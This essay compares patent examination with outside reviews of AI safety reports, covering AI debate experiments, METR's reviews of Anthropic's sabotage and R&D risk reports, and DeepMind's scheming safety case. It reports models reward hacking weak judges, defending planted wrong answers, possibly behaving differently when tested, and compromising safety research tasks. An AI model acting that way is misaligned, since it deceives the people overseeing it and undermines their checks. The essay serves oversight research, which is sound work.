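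Opponents may also lack the access they need to test a safety claim. A company can oppose a patent using only the patent, the public file and whatever prior art it can find. Similarly, anyone with an account can try to bypass a model's safeguards, and one success refutes a claim that they can't be bypassed, just as one old ring defeats Shaddy's claim. But an outsider can't test Anthropic's 0.06% cheating rate without the training records. Testing a model for a dangerous ability may require a version without safeguards, which no developer would give to a competitor. The opponent would have to work under a duty of secrecy, as outside evaluators such as METR already do.

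The European timetable would also be far too slow. Anthropic published system cards in June and September 2026. If an opponent used the full nine months to object to the June card and the case took another 19, the decision would come in October 2028, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. Objections would have to come before release or within a few weeks of it.

### Paying for an opponent

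If safety reports have no natural opponent, a regulator or an industry fund could hire one. An opponent whom the developer chooses and can drop has a reason to withhold objections. Paying per objection would encourage trivial ones. A better arrangement might be a fixed fee plus a bonus for each objection that a neutral panel upholds, with a larger bonus for objections that change a conclusion about risk. The regulator or fund should be able to continue a case even if the developer and the opponent settle.

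Hired opponents could attack claims chosen at random, which rivals won't do. If they refuted 12 of 100 such claims, readers would have a usable minimum for the overall error rate. The 70% figure from European oppositions doesn't provide one, because rivals choose which patents to oppose.

Hired critics would lack the private evidence a rival may hold, such as old invoices. The nearest equivalent is what employees and contractors know. Gray Swan, for example, discovered that its runs were mislabeled because it had done the testing itself. A challenge procedure should therefore accept confidential evidence from insiders as well as arguments from hired critics.

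### Two models argue, and somebody judges

An AI model would be a much cheaper opponent. In a setup called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, true or false, and the judge can ask questions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The team arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Here are the results for people and for some of the AI judges, which had no such belief planted in them:

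| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The result for human judges is encouraging but weaker than it looks. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain only brought them back to chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The gap between the two groups after the arguments, 57.6% against 48.8%, could also be luck.

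Combining the judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the human judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a judge who alone had the wrong answer (17.7%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models. If several AI judges hear a challenge to a safety claim, counting their separate votes is probably safer than requiring a consensus.

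### When an artificial critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second model reviews the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs of models, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no real difference for the other two.

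The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. In the pairs where the critic failed, the judge checked much less on its own after receiving a critic's statement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on an AI critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so longer exchanges may not be worthwhile.

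A critic trained to win may learn to win unfairly, but it can still help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the training used the true answers.

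In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. The team had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think such manipulation is probably the default unless the rules prevent it. A human opponent who gets a bonus for winning is also tempted to manipulate the panel, so the panel needs to check the objection itself.

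In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For a safety report, the point might be whether a particular log file belongs to the new model or the old one, which a person could settle in minutes.

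### Defending a wrong answer

Developers also need to know what happens when a capable model defends something false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies an exchange between a "prover", which defends an answer, and a "verifier", which can accept it, reject it or challenge its weakest part. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the verifier is instructed to challenge by default and to accept only if every part of the argument is sound.

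Zhang and colleagues also work out how many checks such an exchange needs. If each check lets a false claim through with probability *q*, and the person carries out the check correctly with probability *c*, the chance that a false claim passes *n* checks is at most

(1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

A developer might claim that every number in a report matches its records when one in ten doesn't. A check of one randomly chosen number would miss the problem with probability 0.9. If the checker works correctly 90% of the time, the false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.91, and it takes 32 checks to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the checker wrongly faults a correct number 1% of the time, 32 checks would reject an accurate report 28% of the time. One failed check should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone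 rejects the report.

The formula holds only if the developer can't influence which number the checker picks or what the records contain. When an AI verifier chooses its own questions, *q* is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues measured how such verifiers perform. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about this instruction, accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

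The verifier did worse on sincere mistakes. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, 47 of its first answers were wrong, and Haiku accepted seven of those unchanged (14.9%). On a harder set of 513 questions, these are the shares of first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged:

| Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
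| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On these questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini's acceptance was useful but far from sufficient, since 110 of the 268 answers it accepted unchanged were wrong.

The difference between sincere and deliberate errors matters when a developer tests an AI opponent by planting mistakes in a report. A prover that has to defend a wrong answer to an easy question is easy to catch, but one model has already accepted a sincere mistake, and another may well accept it too. Forty-seven mistakes are a small sample. A developer could get a fairer test by using real errors that people found in earlier reports, such as the wrong effort setting in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, as long as the opponent has not seen the corrections.

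## Outside reviews of AI developers' reports

A few organisations review AI developers' safety reports and publish their findings, though nobody yet pays opponents to attack the reports. The most regular reviewer is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. These reviews are the closest existing practice to patent examination, because METR reads the developer's written claims, asks for more evidence and records its objections.

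### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic describes the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The report covers sabotage, meaning actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which customers were already using, was very low but not negligible.

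According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR a full draft on 20 August 2025, with its planned redactions. Anthropic also shared a review by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had told METR everything a researcher would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

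The list exposed an error. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The examiner in the Hwang case accepted a sworn statement without this kind of follow-up.

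METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted interviews with employees who had not seen them but managed only one, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the public text. They covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between model generations and internal research. On balance, METR judged the redactions justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and the final report describes what Anthropic had shared.

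METR graded 16 claims separately, much as a search report marks each document's effect on each claim. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed dangerous goals. METR also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR considered neither problem serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

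An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic fixed many of the original issues, so the review probably improved the report. But the published review covers only the last draft, so readers can't see every objection that Anthropic dealt with.

### Two reports on Claude Opus 4.6

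METR was more open about revisions in 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR published it in March alongside a second review, which covers a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR recommends that readers use the first review because it shows what METR thought of the report as originally received. Readers of a patent register can likewise see both the objection and the amendment.

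Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report, and METR's review also covers the redactions for the public version. METR found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It mainly disputed the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour. METR thought the model might have recognised some tests and behaved differently in them, which would weaken the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so it could have missed other, similar behaviour.

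METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare disasters, because a model that caused a serious incident once every two years on average would have a 96% chance of causing none in its first four weeks. Those weeks are better evidence about what the model can do, since many users would have been trying to get the most out of it.

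In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or its weaker models was very low, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

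METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted it anyway because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable of it. In patent law, an application that leaves out essential instructions fails even if other people later work out how to make the invention. METR had no comparable way to reject the report, so it could only publish both judgements.

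Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evaluations, monitoring and the survey. METR had seen some of this material during other work and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers can't easily tell when a report has left evidence out altogether, whereas a redaction shows them where something is missing.

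### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic changed the terms of outside reviews of its reports in autumn 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the old terms. They saw only the internal version of the August 2026 report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions.

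In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

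METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on computing, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the scores included those of unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

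METR released its findings on 5 November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

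The speed-up mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

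METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The August report covered Mythos 5 and some unreleased models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR's review appeared.

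The dispute was partly about wording. In its public report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

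The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's own main measure, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. "Not yet" suggests that Anthropic knew it was below the threshold, but the figures are too uncertain to establish that. A patent examiner can compare a claim with the description because both are in the application. Here the supporting figures were in the private version, so an ordinary reader could not have noticed the mismatch.

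Anthropic later changed its position. In the week of METR's review, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear from this sequence whether METR's review influenced that decision.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.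 Although METR had far more access than in the pilot, outsiders can check less of its reasoning.

METR has also checked a model before release, though less thoroughly. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It called the result a preliminary assessment.

### Reviews from public documents

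Other reviewers work without inside access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

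DeepMind argued that a model would need both situational awareness (knowing enough about its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans to cause severe harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues challenged the first step with counterexamples that involved no stealth, much as an opponent challenges a patent with a single old document. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

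The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own minimum, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were accidents, so they show that severe harm can occur without stealth, but not how easily a model could cause it deliberately.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had labelled the evidence for one premise "threat modelling and examples" but provided only a short analogy with human employees. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 staff. More inside access might have settled this quickly. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it only as research. Patent examiners don't have this problem, because the purpose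 of a patent application is always to get a patent.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing the tests. This openness made detailed criticism possible. Counting objections would therefore be a poor way to compare developers, because a vaguer safety case could attract fewer of them.

Norway's Simula likewise judged the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card without testing the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down for all users to comply with a US export-control order.

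Simula's most serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card included a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions and at handling self-harm risks. Simula's researchers objected, too, to a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. They saw similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so they did not consider the problem specific to Anthropic.

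A complaint about emphasis is harder to settle than one about a missing number. For example, a sevenfold increase is alarming if the earlier rate was 5% but much less so if it was 0.01%. There would be less room for argument if a card's summary had to list every safety metric that got worse, with the old and new rates.

### The lattice cryptography panel

Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) while people were speculating online about AI breaking encryption. Anthropic had shared results that its AI had found with several of the group's members on 16 November 2026, and the group published its assessment two weeks later.

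The results concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems about grids of points and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The most important was a quantum method for attacking some problems on structured lattices, the kind behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the method's running time grows roughly as

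*n*^O(log *n*)

when the number of components stays fixed, where *n* is the size of each component. As *n* increases, this grows much more slowly than experts had expected.

The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by adding more components. The group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more work than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. It used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much work it would take. It expected the attack to improve but still recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum systems.

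The assessment is useful because it explains what the result means for systems that people use. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had found a much faster attack might have delayed adopting the new standards. The group warned that delay would prolong reliance on systems that are easier for a quantum computer to break.

CIRG also gave weight to a negative result. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream systems using unstructured lattices, and other findings strengthened the theory behind those systems. A failed search for attacks, like a patent search that finds no relevant prior art, is more informative if readers know how thorough it was. The group therefore asked AI developers to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

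### Six differences from patent examination

The table compares these reviews with examination at the EPO.

| | Patent examination | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The office receives the whole application, and anyone can read it after publication | The developer decides what reviewers see beyond public documents |
| Published reasons | The objections and replies go into a public register | Reviewers publish reasons, though Anthropic can redact METR's |
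| Reply | The applicant answers objections in writing | Anthropic and DeepMind could comment before publication |
| Amendment | The applicant may change the claims but not add matter | The developer may change anything or nothing |
| Power to refuse | The office can refuse the patent | Reviewers can only criticise |
| Payment | The applicant pays fees to the office | METR takes no money from Anthropic but uses its AI models free of charge |

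Partway through the eleven-week study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. A patent applicant who fails to answer an examiner's letter loses the application, but Anthropic lost at most some readers' trust by dropping the check.

A developer's right to reply to a review should not include control over the reviewer's words. A patent applicant can dispute an examiner's letter but can't rewrite it. Anthropic, by contrast, could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests before METR approved the final text. A developer could instead flag factual errors and confidential information, and print any other disagreement as a reply beneath the review.

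Patent applicants cannot add new matter to an application after filing, which stops them from claiming things they had not invented when they filed. Safety reports have no filing date to protect, so developers should be free to add new evidence. But a conclusion deserves more suspicion if it stays the same when the developer replaces the evidence for it. METR publishes reviews of both versions of a report, which lets readers notice when this happens.

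**Power to refuse.** METR's finding in May that the evidence was inadequate did not require Anthropic to act. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can dismiss METR.

SE Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Free use of AI models can be worth millions of dollars. METR has also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits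 having no proof.

Anthropic counts METR as independent and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no cash from Anthropic and discloses conflicts. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR's sharp criticism in May is hard to reconcile with the idea that it merely approves what Anthropic writes. SE Gyges's criticism came a month before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without a veto, and the announcement addresses part of it. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

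In all four rounds, from the pilot to November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. METR could have agreed because the reports were accurate or because its reviews were lenient. One way to tell would be to give the same unredacted material to a second team with no ties to Anthropic or METR, have each team list its objections without seeing the other's, and compare the lists.

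Patent offices, like outside reviewers paid by AI developers, get money from the people whose work they examine. This does less damage to a patent office's independence because the applicant can't choose the examiner, set the terms of the examination, or end it and still get the patent. A regulator could similarly collect the developer's fee and choose the reviewer.

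## How much to check before a claim is relied on

Whoever pays for outside reviews also has to decide how much to check each claim. Patent scholars have argued about a similar choice since 2001, when many critics wanted the US patent office to examine applications more carefully.

### Lemley's case for light examination

Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, agreed that the office granted many bad patents but argued that it was right not to examine applications much more closely. An examiner spent about 18 hours in total on an application, spread over two to three years. When courts gave a final judgment on a patent's validity, they found it invalid 46% of the time.

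Few patents ever affected anyone. Owners took at most about 2% of their patents to court, and fewer than 0.2% reached trial. Lemley, a law professor, estimated that owners either litigated or licensed for royalties only about 5% of their patents. They let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. Examining every application more carefully would therefore mean spending most of the extra effort on patents that nobody would ever use. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for leaving a fact undiscovered because finding it would cost more than it is worth.

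Lemley estimated what would happen if examiners spent 36 hours on each application instead of 18. He assumed that the cost of taking a new application through the office would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, and that the office would grant 10% fewer patents. Applicants would then pay $1.52 billion more a year. Companies were spending about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing, so 10% fewer patents would save them about $262 million a year, roughly a sixth of the added cost.

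Lemley also tried assumptions that favoured his critics. Even if the extra hours eliminated 46% of the patents that companies fought over or licensed, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. He concluded that society should leave the detailed work to the courts, where lawyers and experts spend hundreds or thousands of hours on the few patents that matter.

These sums cover legal and administrative costs, but not the higher prices customers pay because of an invalid patent or the products competitors drop to avoid a lawsuit. Patently-O (2004) quotes a related objection from an article by Ghosh and Kesan, that Lemley had not given proper attention to the benefits of a patent system.

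### What happens when examiners get less time

Lemley had to guess how many patents the extra hours would stop. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated the number using the office's promotion system, which gives examiners less time per application as they move up in grade. A grade 7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence, and a grade 14 examiner gets 23.4. For compound tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. The office assigns applications largely at random within each technical unit, so senior examiners can't simply choose the easy ones.

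Frakes and Wasserman collected data on 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017 and compared the same examiners at different grades. They adjusted for years of experience, which was necessary because earlier research had found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, as Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014) points out. Even so, examiners granted more patents when they had less time, and several signs suggest that many of the extra grants were mistakes:

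| Measure | Grade 14 compared with grade 7 |
|---|---|
| Share of prior art citations that came from the examiner | 5.1 percentage points lower |
| Approval rate at the European and Japanese offices, for US patents also filed there | 7.0 percentage points lower |
| Later use in lawsuits, per application | 1.78 times as high |
| Later reviews opened by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, per application | 3.55 times as high |

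The European and Japanese decisions are the best evidence of error, because examiners there judged the same inventions without the American time limits. The lawsuit figure is harder to interpret, because examiners who grant more patents also give owners more patents to sue over. The figure for reviews is very imprecise.

Lack of time is a more likely explanation for most of the gap than reduced supervision, which also comes with promotion and could by itself lead to more grants. In the European and Japanese comparison, 5.6 of the 7.0 points had already appeared by grade 12, before examiners gain even partial authority to sign their own decisions.

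Rushed examiners seem to make fewer mistakes when rejecting applications than when granting them. According to the article's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal a rejection when the examiner had been short of time. This is probably because US law, as Frakes and Wasserman explain elsewhere, presumes that an application meets the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a defect has no grounds for refusing it. A safety review would have the same weakness if it counted unchecked claims as accepted.

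### Two calculations with opposite answers

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 27%, where Lemley had assumed 10%. Their annual totals are:

| Effect of doubling examination time | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| More examiner hours | $660 million | |
| Fewer lawsuits | | $491 million |
| Fewer Patent Trial and Appeal Board reviews | | $112 million |
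| Fewer rounds of letters with applicants | | $301 million |
| Total | $660 million | $904 million |

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the patent office is irrationally ignorant and should examine more thoroughly. On these figures, the result depends on the saving from fewer letters, because the other two savings come to only $603 million. A saving from fewer letters would be surprising, since a more careful examiner might well raise more objections. But they found that examiners with less time sent more letters per application, possibly because their rushed objections took longer to resolve.

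The two calculations also use different costs for extra examination. Lemley assumed an extra $10,000 per new application, including lawyers' fees. Frakes and Wasserman's $660 million works out at about $1,500 per application because it covers only the office's expenses. A 27% cut in Lemley's $2.62 billion would save about $710 million, which is more than Frakes and Wasserman's cost but less than half of Lemley's. Better evidence on what lawyers would charge to answer a more thorough examiner could therefore settle much of the dispute.

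The estimates also assume that giving examiners more time would undo the harm caused by giving them less. Frakes and Wasserman predict 44% fewer pairings of a patent with a lawsuit, which matches a reversal of the promotion effect (1 − 1/1.78). This assumption might not hold if the office had to hire thousands of new examiners, who might be less able than the current ones. However, the savings could also be larger than estimated, because the estimates leave out the higher prices and blocked inventions that bad patents cause. The evidence that rushed examiners grant more bad patents is stronger than the evidence for either dollar total.

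*Do Patent Lawsuits Target Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) reports that patents of doubtful validity are more likely to end up in court. This finding partly supports Lemley, because it means the later check tends to reach the patents that need it.

### The backlog and AI agents at the US office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the pressure on patent examiners in November 2026. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, about 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision in January 2025. The patent office set a goal of fewer than 599,000 and had reduced the number to about 756,000 by August 2026.

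At that average pace, the office would reach its goal in about three years. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach it before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. To reduce the backlog, the office has required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and given them more AI search tools. Examiners and others told GAO that these measures could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination.

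An examiner who must handle 10% more applications in the same hours has about 16.4 hours for each instead of 18. Nearly 50 examiners in earlier focus groups told GAO (2025) that they already prioritized the number of applications they finished over the quality of their reviews.

The shrinking backlog also doesn't include work that has moved to later rounds of examination, because an application leaves the backlog when it gets a first decision, even if the argument then continues for years. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the average wait for a final decision grew by 11%. Applicants whose claims an examiner has rejected can pay for another round, and Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes a surge in such requests partly to the office's progress on new applications.

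*USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the office's acting commissioner for patents, said giving AI agents to examiners "can shorten" the review process "to one year" because examiners could pick up the phone and have conversations. Talking to an applicant can clear up a misunderstanding faster than another exchange of letters, but it doesn't uncover an earlier document that nobody has found.

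How the office uses the saved hours will matter more than how many it saves. If an agent saves six of the 18 hours, the examiner could use them to search further or to start another application, and the goal of reducing the backlog is a reason to start another application. The best agent in PatEx-Bench ended up with less than a third of the references that human examiners had cited, so a shorter human search could let more bad patents through. The office could test this by giving agents to a random half of its examiners and having other examiners repeat a sample of searches from both halves.

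### The presumption that a granted patent is valid

US law presumes that a granted patent is valid. A company sued for infringement can still challenge the patent, but it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies in most civil cases. In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this standard applies even to earlier work that the examiner never saw, though a jury may give that work more weight than evidence the examiner considered. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about a pedal patent, the Court had observed that the reason for the presumption seemed much weaker because the patent office had not considered an earlier patent by Asano.

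Inter partes review at the patent office uses a lower standard of proof than court does. If the evidence makes it 65% likely that an old document defeats a claim, the claim would fall in the review but would probably survive in court. The 65% is only an illustration, since the law doesn't set percentages.

A strong presumption of validity is hard to justify after 18 hours of examination. Lemley argues that courts shouldn't defer to the patent office's technical expertise, because the parties to a lawsuit spend much longer on the same issue. According to one study cited in GAO's *Intellectual Property*, about 40% of litigated patents are found invalid, although litigated patents may not be typical.

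Although no law presumes that a developer's safety claims are true, critics often have to disprove a published figure without access to the records behind it. Readers could instead give a claim as much trust as its checks justify. A number that nobody outside the company has traced to its source would rest on the developer's word, while one that another organisation had confirmed with a new test would deserve more confidence. Readers can do this only if the report lists who checked each claim and how.

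### Years to correct a patent, days to release a model

Lemley's argument relies on a second chance to catch mistakes. A patent can last twenty years, and a competitor can challenge it when it starts to matter. A later correction never undoes all the harm, since customers don't get back the extra they paid and a company that dropped its product has lost the sales. Still, most bad patents do little damage before anyone challenges them.

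A developer may rely on a safety claim within days, and METR had only ten days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A developer can't take back weights it has published. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model but can't undo misuse that has already happened.

The patent examiners Lemley describes can't tell which applications will matter in ten years, but the safety claims that decide a release are obvious in advance, like the drug patents in Karshtedt's proposal. Karshtedt doesn't take a side in the dispute over rational ignorance, because both sides could accept thorough examination where a patent's value is foreseeable. The same reasoning supports checking most safety claims lightly and the few that decide a release thoroughly, as long as the thorough check happens before the release.

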